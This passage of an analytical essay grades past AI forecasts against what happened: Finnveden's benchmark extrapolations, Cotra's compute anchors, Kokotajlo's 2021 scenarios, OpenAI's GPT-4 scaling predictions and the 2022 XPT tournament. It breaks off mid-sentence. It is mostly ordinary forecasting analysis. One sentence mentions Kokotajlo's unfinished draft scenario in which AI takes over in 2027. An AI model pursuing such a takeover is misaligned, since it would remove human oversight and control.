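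Cotra's neural-network anchors start from a brain-sized network instead, and under Chinchilla a network of that size needs much more training. When Finnveden put the new numbers into his copy of her model, the text for a trillion-parameter network rose from about 1.6 × 10¹¹ to 2.1 × 10¹³ tokens, or 130-fold. He also raised the exponent that links training examples to parameters from 0.8 to 1, which adds another factor of three for a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters:

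log₁₀(130 × 3) ≈ 2.6

His full calculation gave an increase of about 2.5 orders of magnitude in the median requirement.

A cheaper way to train models seemingly shouldn't make human-level AI more expensive, since developers can keep using the old method. One reply is that the old estimate was too low, because a brain-sized network trained on so little text would never have used most of its capacity. But a network trained on enough text is also more capable for its size, so it may not need to be as large as a brain. Cotra's anchors can't account for this because they fix the network's size in advance. A forecast based on performance handles such a discovery better.

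The split also removed a reason to trust both forecasts. In 2020 Finnveden noticed that his curves approached the maximum at about the number of parameters in Cotra's median estimate, and he took this as some evidence that her median was roughly right. The match was never strong evidence, because her 80% range ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters.

### When the tests ran out

By early 2023 GPT-4 had scored almost the maximum on ARC and HellaSwag. In late 2024 DeepSeek-V3 came close on DROP, with a score of 91.6. Its training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times as much as GPT-3's. DeepSeek estimated that the run cost about $6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

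Progress on WinoGrande has been slower. On a leaderboard of open models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the top score rose from 72.1% in August 2023 to 88.4% in February 2024, only slightly better than GPT-4 and well below the human 94%. The top model was small, and developers competing on a public leaderboard have an incentive to train on similar questions, so the score may overstate its ability.

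Nobody can give a date for most of the other tests because developers stopped reporting scores on them. Epoch AI still includes nine of GPT-3's tests in its capabilities index, but it relies on the developers' own scores for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, so it had to combine many tests into one scale to follow progress over a longer period.

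Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks, including more than ten from the GPT-3 paper. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in the scores:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

A value near 1 means the test no longer distinguishes the leading models. On 500 mathematics problems, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gap is about a third of the standard error, which gives a saturation of 0.92. Saturation was high, at 0.7 or more, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks and on 54.5% of those more than five years old.

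That is lower than one might expect for tests this old, and it doesn't translate directly into Finnveden's terms. A benchmark can saturate well below the maximum score, as one did with its leading models at about 79%. Leaderboards for old tests also often omit the newest models, which makes the top five look more spread out than they are.

### How far off was the compute estimate?

GPT-4 is a reasonable test case, although its average rescaled score on the four tests was 87%, and calling that "near-optimal" is generous. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, a little over two years after the GPT-3 paper. If methods improved 3-fold a year, the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it were equivalent to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is almost exactly the minimum Finnveden thought might be enough, and about 100 to 1,000 times less than he thought would likely be needed.

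The cost was also lower than he expected. At his own 2020 price for compute, GPT-4's training run comes to about $90 million, against $1 billion to $10 billion in his forecast for 2025 to 2030. He had allowed about a factor of ten for better methods, which was right for 2022, and a further factor of ten for better hardware, which GPT-4 mostly didn't need. He underestimated progress, as he had suspected he would, because he set the compute requirement too high. He had extended the curves too cautiously and used a scaling law that overstated the compute needed to reach a low loss.

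Finnveden's forecast looks better under a stricter reading of "near-optimal". If the term means 95% on every benchmark, WinoGrande alone leaves the forecast unresolved. In the discussion of his 2023 update, Finnveden read his revised curves as reaching a rescaled average of 90% about one order of magnitude beyond the models of the time, and 95% about three orders beyond them. Three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the lower end of his original range, and no one has trained at that scale. Even Grok 4, if Epoch AI's larger estimate is right, used about 50 times less. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave its best guess that no leading company had made a run much larger than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025.

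But the last few points on these tests are a poor guide to ability. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in the answer keys of many popular benchmarks, and corrected or removed bad questions from fifteen of them. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the tests. On the corrected tests, leading models still made real mistakes on simple tasks such as primary-school word problems, and the errors in the answer keys had hidden these mistakes.

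### The price of a word

In 2020 OpenAI charged about one cent for 250 tokens from GPT-3, or 0.006 cents a word. Finnveden assumed that the price would rise in proportion to model size. By his scaling rule, a model trained with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute would be 750 to 2,800 times as large, so a word would cost 4 to 16 cents. He expected better chips and methods to cut that at least tenfold, to less than a cent. For comparison, a person paid $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute costs about 1.1 cents a word.

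One cent a word is about $7,000 per million tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 at $60 per million output tokens, or 0.008 cents a word, and GPT-5 in 2025 at $10, or 0.0014 cents a word. Even o1-pro, a 2025 reasoning model with an unusually high price of $600 per million, cost less than a tenth of a cent a word. Users also pay for the text that reasoning models write while working out an answer. If a model wrote 100 words of reasoning for every word of its answer, each word of the answer would still cost only about 0.85 cents at GPT-4's launch price.

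The forecast was right by a wide margin, mainly because models needed far fewer parameters than Finnveden expected. He thought they would need hundreds of trillions, but the biggest models in use by late 2025 had a few trillion.

### The three kinds of office work

Automation has gone furthest in customer service. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. A year later its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. Cotra's example, which Finnveden quoted, was a start-up that automated drive-through orders for McDonald's. In 2024 McDonald's ended its trial of automated ordering in more than 100 restaurants.

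AI is less advanced at personal-assistant work because it involves acting on someone's behalf as well as answering questions. GPT-6 Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks on a test of operating a computer, which is too many for an assistant that books flights with the user's money.

People now ask chatbots every day to do most of the research-assistant tasks on the list, such as copy-editing, summarising papers, finding references and writing routine code. Models still can't do the whole job, as Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work showed.

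Finnveden overestimated progress when he expected near-optimal scores to be "more than sufficient" for this work. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag in 2023 but could not do a personal assistant's job. Agents that can do parts of that job came later, after developers had trained models to reason at length and use software, and his curves measured neither skill. The tests reached their limits sooner and more cheaply than he expected, but they were a weaker guide to useful work than he had hoped. These errors partly cancel, so his implied date of 2025 to 2030 for automating these tasks looks about right. So far, he has also been right that this level of AI would not transform the economy.

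## Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts: the same model with a lower compute requirement

Finnveden used test scores to estimate a compute requirement that Cotra had to guess. In March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later the founder of the AI Futures Project, kept Cotra's model but argued that her guess was far too high. That August he published a story about the years 2022 to 2026 that has become one of the best-known AI forecasts.

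### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, or twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs). Projects that really used 10²³ FLOP would then have used 10³⁵. He asked how likely researchers would have been to build transformative AI by the end of 2020, which amounts to asking whether 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with 2020 methods. Cotra's distribution gave about a 50% chance, by his reading of her chart. His own estimate was 90%, or 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement.

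He backed this up with five projects that researchers might try:

- OmegaStar is a scaled-up version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It is as large as a human brain and trains on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, which takes about a tenth of the budget.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that splits tasks into parts and hands them to copies of itself. Researchers keep the best of 50,000 such systems and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
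- Crystal Nights is a simulation of evolution. It would have to be a million times more efficient than nature to fit the budget.
- Skunkworks searches for engineering designs by testing them in very detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph is a rough simulation of a scanned human brain, which researchers improve over many trial runs.

A commenter pointed out that the budget for Amp(GPT-7) allows only one token for each call to the model. At a thousand tokens per call, the selection process would take about 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested testing Neuromorph with a similar search to simulate a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. That search would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost $3, yet he knew of no convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron separately.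 Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would only raise the cost to $300. Kokotajlo ranked Neuromorph last of the five but still gave it better than even odds.

These objections don't refute Kokotajlo's 90% estimate, because only one project has to work. But he conceded in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that he had described how to train the systems and left readers to judge whether they would transform the world, so his estimate was as much a judgement as Cotra's.

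### How the requirement sets the date

The thought experiment alone doesn't give a date near 2030. In a footnote, Kokotajlo calculated the median for a reader who thought 10³⁵ FLOP had an 80% chance of being enough. He scaled up all of Cotra's probability below 10³⁵ FLOP in proportion, so her 30% mark became the 48% mark and the median moved from about 2050 to a little after 2040. The same method gives a median shortly before 2040 even for a reader who was certain that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. He considered the method conservative because it leaves an abrupt drop in probability at 10³⁵ FLOP, where a realistic curve would taper off. Still, projects designed to use 10³⁵ FLOP are weak evidence that a millionth of that would be enough.

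Kokotajlo's distribution was much lower. In the discussion of *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, he wrote that swapping Cotra's distribution for one he found reasonable, and changing nothing else, gives a median of about 2030. A rough reconstruction of her model, with her other inputs unchanged, shows why this input matters so much.

| Compute requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Year a developer can first afford it |
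|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 2029 |
| 10³¹ | 2034 |
| 10³³ | 2039 |
| 10³⁵ | 2048 |
| 10³⁷ | 2063 |

The compute requirement determines how much effective compute developers need, and the other inputs determine how soon they reach it. On Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year until around 2040, then about 1.4-fold a year once spending and efficiency have reached their ceilings. Her anchors covered thirteen orders of magnitude, so reasonable people could choose very different requirements. By comparison, Kokotajlo found that assuming Moore's law would certainly continue moved her median only to about 2045.

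In this reconstruction, a date of 2030 corresponds to a requirement of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a million times GPT-3's training compute. That now looks too low. Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed, and Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If the trend continued, the largest runs passed 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2025. Even if efficiency has improved only 2-fold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the largest runs should be reaching that level around now, yet the economy has not been transformed. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's distribution, because the requirement is only its median, but it rules out roughly half of it.

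If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Kokotajlo's date will have been right because two errors offset each other. His compute requirement was too low, and the growth he expected was too slow. Cotra's medium-horizon requirement gives about 2032 once the growth and ceiling of efficiency are corrected. Kokotajlo expected faster growth than Cotra did, but still too slow. He thought that if 10³¹ FLOP was enough, transformative AI would probably arrive by 2030, and on the recent trend the largest runs will reach that level in 2027.

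### The story of 2022 to 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. To estimate costs, he made Cotra's rates of improvement about 50% faster and assumed that companies would spend a little less than she expected. He worked out the rest mostly by asking what people would do next with the technology they had.

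| Year | Claim | Basis | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The big laboratories have GPT-3-sized models trained on images and video | Compute | Most of their largest models handled only text | Miss, overestimate |
| 2022 | Tuned chatbots are fun but erratic | Story | ChatGPT launched in November | Hit |
| 2023 | The largest run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a year | Compute | GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million and took months | Cost close, length wrong |
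| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | Story | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion | Hit |
| 2024 | The largest run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ | Hit |
| 2024 | Models that reason in long chains of text lose their way | Story | Largely true until o1-preview in September | Mostly a hit |
| 2024 | Chatbot growth slows | Story | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled | Miss, underestimate |
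| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Story | The shortage continued | Miss, overestimate |
| 2025 | A dollar buys ten times as much compute as in 2020 | Compute | About ten times | Hit |
| 2025 | Training takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020 | Compute | About 1/240 | Miss, underestimate |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Story | Reasoning models spread | Hit |
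| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Story | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 | Miss, underestimate |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious economic work | Story | The best agent matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects | Hit |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Story | Over a billion people use AI | Underestimate |
| 2026 | AI has not sped up world economic growth | Story | Its effect is still hard to find in the statistics | Hit |

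The story's most impressive number is its compute figure for 2024. It was close for models released that year, but less clearly so for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 range from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to more than 10²⁶, at least twice Kokotajlo's figure. Kokotajlo also explained the plateau fairly well, since he expected companies to spend their money on tuning existing models. The plateau lasted through 2025 according to estimates of that year's training runs by his own group, the AI Futures Project, but not according to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

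He was less consistent about model size. He predicted that the largest models would have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and that nothing would be substantially bigger in 2024, but that models would have "trillions" of parameters in 2025. The 2025 figure was about right. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) pointed to Nvidia slides showing a GPT model with 2 trillion parameters.

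The claims about costs in 2025 can be checked directly against Cotra's inputs. Her rates imply a 4-fold gain in price-performance and a 5.7-fold gain in efficiency over five years, or 23-fold together. Making that growth 50% faster gives:

23^1.5 ≈ 110

This matches Kokotajlo's statement that a model costing $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025, a 100-fold gain. The actual gain was about 2,400-fold. He was right about the price of compute but underestimated the gain in efficiency by about 1.4 orders of magnitude. Although he is known for expecting fast progress, he made nearly the same mistake as Cotra.

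He also wrongly predicted how developers would build agents. In the story, they train language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which he graded the story, Kokotajlo said that companies had instead trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research. He noted that Cicero's opponents hadn't known they were playing a machine, and he thought they could have tricked it if they had.

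By 2026 the claim about assistants had held up best for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those on METR's tests, provided the result is easy and cheap to check. The story's assistants also play video games with their users, which hasn't caught on. Kokotajlo attributed this to the cost of processing video and the small revenue companies could expect. AI models were also slow to get better at playing games. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 first finished Pokémon Red, a children's game from 1996, in May 2026.

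The story's political forecasts did worse. In the story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship divide the internet into territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its own software, and Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he found its effect hard to judge because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. He also predicted that self-driving cars would make no real progress, but by the end of 2024 Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

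### Skill, luck and a lean towards speed

In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including American limits on chip exports to China, which Kokotajlo had forecast for 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader judged 19 of 35 of Kokotajlo's claims for 2022 to 2024 completely right. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

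That 54% is hard to interpret, because a story with many claims will get some right, and "the hype is building" was an easy prediction. For comparison, State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits among 59 graded forecasts, or 53%. Those forecasts covered only the year ahead, but the forecasters deliberately chose unlikely events. Kokotajlo asked anyone who criticised the story with hindsight to produce an equally detailed one from 2021 that was more accurate. Other detailed stories from 2021 would be the best comparison, but few people wrote them.

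The strongest evidence of Kokotajlo's skill is that he foresaw the order of technical changes, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and finally to agents. He worked this out by asking what the obvious next step would be, and admitted that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the story about right when it came out, so part of his advantage was that he listened to a small group of well-informed people and wrote the forecast down.

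He had also come to expect early AGI before he published either forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median date for AGI as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 in November 2020, four months before the thought experiment. He may have used the argument about 10³⁵ FLOP to explain his view to others, but it can't have first led him to that view.

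Kokotajlo's misses went in both directions, which is good evidence that a general lean towards speed doesn't explain his hits. He expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were, and chip factories, propaganda and game-playing companions to advance faster than they did. But he underestimated efficiency, revenue growth, the number of users and progress at Diplomacy, and the reader who graded the early years also found the story too pessimistic about capabilities. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts real progress at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

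However, Kokotajlo's correct forecasts don't test his low compute requirement. Someone who accepted Cotra's estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP could have written the same story up to 2026, and Kokotajlo thought many readers who expected transformative AI to take more than 20 years had found it plausible. The requirement matters in the part he never published, an unfinished draft in which AI takes over in 2027.

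## GPT-4: predictions made inside a laboratory

Kokotajlo had to guess how much companies would spend, how fast their methods would improve and what the resulting models could do. A company about to train a model knows its own budget and methods, so it has to predict only what the model will be able to do, and it finds out within months. OpenAI made two such predictions for GPT-4 in 2022, one about the model's loss and the other about its ability to write code.

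### Predicting the loss

OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains. OpenAI wrote that the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which presumably means that the largest of them used a ten-thousandth as much. If GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that model took about 2 × 10²¹, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total.

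Extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 sounds reckless, but loss changes slowly. When model size and data grow in balance, the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula combine into a single exponent for compute:

0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

10,000^0.15 ≈ 4

By that formula, 10,000 times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss to about a quarter. A forecaster can predict the large model's loss quite closely if the small models follow a smooth curve and the estimate of c is good.

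OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. It published a chart but didn't state the size of the error. The chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't check the fit against the actual amounts of compute.

### Predicting the coding score

The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula, with positive constants α and k:

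−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's typical pass rate is 14%, which makes the left side about 2. If k is 0.1, a thousand times the compute halves the left side to about 1, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 37%. With unlimited compute, the left side would fall to zero and the model would solve every problem every time.

A single problem that a model never solves makes the average of the logarithms infinite, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the test. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and predicted GPT-4's pass rate in each group from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4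 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The prediction therefore covered problems that small models could already solve some of the time. OpenAI guessed that the formula also holds for the hardest 15, which matter most for forecasting new abilities, but it had no way to test that. It also did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67%, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5.

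### When OpenAI fixed the predictions

OpenAI made the loss prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. It recorded the HumanEval predictions before the run ended, using only information from before the run began. TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* quotes OpenAI's March 2023 launch announcement, in which the company said it had spent six months aligning the model, so both predictions must date from 2022.

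Nobody outside OpenAI saw the predictions until GPT-4 was released, so the public has only the company's word for when they were made and can't tell whether it also made predictions that failed. The announcement called GPT-4 the company's first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance, so this ability was new in 2022 even for a laboratory with full control of the method.

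### Abilities that jump or reverse

OpenAI named one kind of ability that remained hard to predict. An example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, hindsight neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, after a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. The outcome is irrelevant, but it tends to mislead models. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have underestimated GPT-4.

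A few months before GPT-4's training ended, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not. They compared loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day, which can vary far more. Two co-authors, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had helped to discover the scaling laws.

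One example was adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. On MMLU, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 60%. Google's code-writing models improved little as their size grew about a hundredfold, then went from a 6% success rate to 13% when their size doubled.

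Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was dangerous. Predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies build bigger models, but nobody knows in advance which harmful abilities those models will have.

Part of the suddenness comes from how people score the tests. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. Accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% per digit then give 0.8%, 8% and 80% for the whole answer, close to GPT-3's results. The underlying skill could have improved fairly steadily while the score jumped. OpenAI's HumanEval method takes advantage of this by tracking small changes in low pass rates. However, Lourie and colleagues point out that a better measure removes only some of the jumps.

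*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to wrong answers. A model scores a point only if it gives the right option more probability than every wrong one. Larger models give the right option more probability, but they may also give more to a plausible wrong one, so their scores don't necessarily rise.

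### How far other predictions reach

Other attempts can help show whether OpenAI's success was a single lucky case. For Epoch AI, David Owen tested Finnveden's approach on 36 models from 11 designs. He counted each model's compute as the amount a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss.

The error of about 6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute was for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The error was larger for larger increases in compute. On individual tasks, more than half of the predictions were off by less than 10%, but a few were off by much more, especially on multiple-choice tasks.

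Owen took 80% on BIG-Bench as human level and forecast that models would pass it at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 isn't a clean test of this forecast, because OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into its training data. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 83.6% on BIG-Bench Hard six months after the forecast. That is close to the prediction, although Google had the model reason step by step, which usually raises scores on this test.

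In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating OpenAI's coding prediction in public. They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, on two sets of mathematics problems. On the easier set, their predictions for the largest model were reliable only with data from runs within about 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of it. With smaller runs alone, the fitted constants were unstable. They used only 128 problems from each set and took the logarithm of the average pass rate, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms. They suggested that OpenAI's sorting of problems by difficulty might explain some of its better results.

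Meta extrapolated further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC's school science questions, based on training runs of up to 10²² FLOP. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,800 times as much. Meta predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that into a score, which was only slightly too low. The conversion also used data from Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small runs, so Meta extrapolated the scores over less than that 3,800-fold range.

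The Marin project's Delphi forecast relied on runs with 300 times less compute than the target. For a later run of a model that activates only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters at a time, the team again published its forecast in advance, predicting a loss of 2.252. According to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), the actual loss was lower, so the forecast underestimated the model's performance.

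| Forecaster | Prediction | Largest run used, compared with the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on code | 1/10,000 | Accurate, but no error published |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's HumanEval pass rates | 1/1,000 | Accurate except on the easiest problems |
| Meta | Llama 3's ARC score | 1/3,800 | Slightly too low |
| Marin | Delphi's loss | 1/300 | Within 0.2% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pythia's mathematics scores | 1/30 to 1/100 | Unreliable from smaller runs |
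| Epoch AI | Average BIG-Bench Hard score | 1/10 | Off by about 6 points |

The companies have the best results in the table, and they also chose which results to publish. But a laboratory does have real advantages in making these predictions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that very small models are extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. Even then, repeated estimates agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because each gave a different value for the loss that can't be removed. A company can pay for thorough tuning and use the same training data for the small runs and the large one. Using the same data matters because two models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities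 only if they learned from the same data.

### Across model families

An outside forecaster has to predict the performance of models from several companies, trained on different data with methods that keep changing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each test fitted a method to older models and used it to predict how well the best newer ones would perform.

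The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when it started from training compute. A release date reflects both growing compute and better methods, while a fit to compute within one family misses the improvements that later families bring, so it predicts scores that are too low. The evidence is thin, because there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. When the team skipped the general ability score, compute predicted benchmarks slightly better than the date did.

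Pimpale and colleagues then used dates to forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by January 2026. They worried that this was too low because it ignored reasoning models. The best score a major developer had reported by then was about 81%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about 6 percentage points too high.

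Some abilities depend on compute much more steadily than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that near-best open models reach at each level of compute, then checked whether the curve still held for models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models that the curve covered was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The test included only levels of compute that older models had already reached, so it doesn't show whether the curve holds for bigger models.

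Mathematics was the main exception. In their separate estimate by model size, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on hard competition problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast from the early period that assumed a model's size fixed its mathematical ability would have been about 90 points too low.

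### The limits of range

The predictions about GPT-4 are the clearest case of a compute-anchored forecast that was right for the stated reason, but they tested only the link from compute to capability. OpenAI knew the compute, kept the method fixed and had chosen the tests, so it didn't need to forecast budgets, chip prices or algorithmic efficiency. Errors in those inputs caused much of the trouble with the forecasts by Cotra and the CSET researchers.

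A ten-year forecast also has to extrapolate much further than OpenAI did. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 6 × 10¹¹ in ten years, almost twelve orders of magnitude, while OpenAI's predictions covered three or four. Finnveden tried to extrapolate scores over three to six orders of magnitude of compute with public data, and greatly overestimated the compute needed to reach them.

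Even a perfect forecast of loss would have had limited value after 2024, because reasoning models gained much of their ability from training that text-prediction loss curves don't describe. Long-range forecasts of scores on HumanEval, a coding test, would also have had limited value. Anthropic reported a score of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, less than two years after OpenAI recorded its predictions, so there was little improvement left for a ten-year forecast to predict.

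## The 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about both compute and benchmarks

In the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was finishing GPT-4's training run, 169 people forecast what the largest training runs would cost and how well AI would do on tests. They were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, ran from June to October. The tournament was mainly about threats to humanity, but its AI questions covered both the inputs to progress and the results, so we can compare what one group of people expected for each.

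### How the tournament worked

The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk generally. They worked on 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Each person first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went.

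Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2050, so for the long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments, as Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Reciprocal scoring assumes that the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to look for the true answer. If everyone relies on the same outdated facts, it rewards them for repeating those facts.

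Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions about compute. Five or six of the experts specialised in AI, so the expert figures come mostly from people who study other risks.

### Spending, chips and efficiency

Hadshar and the institute used forecasts from three of the tournament's questions as inputs to Cotra's 2020 model. The questions covered the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment, the lowest retail price of a processor for a given speed, and the improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet. The table gives the superforecasters' medians.

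| Input | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra, 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the dearest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | About $100 million for GPT-4 (2022), $490 million for Grok 4 (2025) |
| Years for that cost to double afterwards | 8.4 | 2 at first | About 0.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | About 10¹⁸ for Grok 4 |
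| Years for the compute needed to halve | 1.6 | 2 to 3.5 | About 0.7 |

Spending was by far their worst forecast. GPT-4's training run ended two months before the forecasts closed, and it had already cost roughly three times the median forecast for the end of 2024. OpenAI hadn't announced the model, but the question covered unreleased models too. Hadshar notes that the forecasters didn't bring up the possibility of a larger unreleased run. Cotra had in 2020, when she guessed that the largest unreleased run might have used two to eight times as much compute as the largest published one.

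The long-range figures were much further off. A cost that doubles every 8.4 years grows between 2024 and 2050 to:

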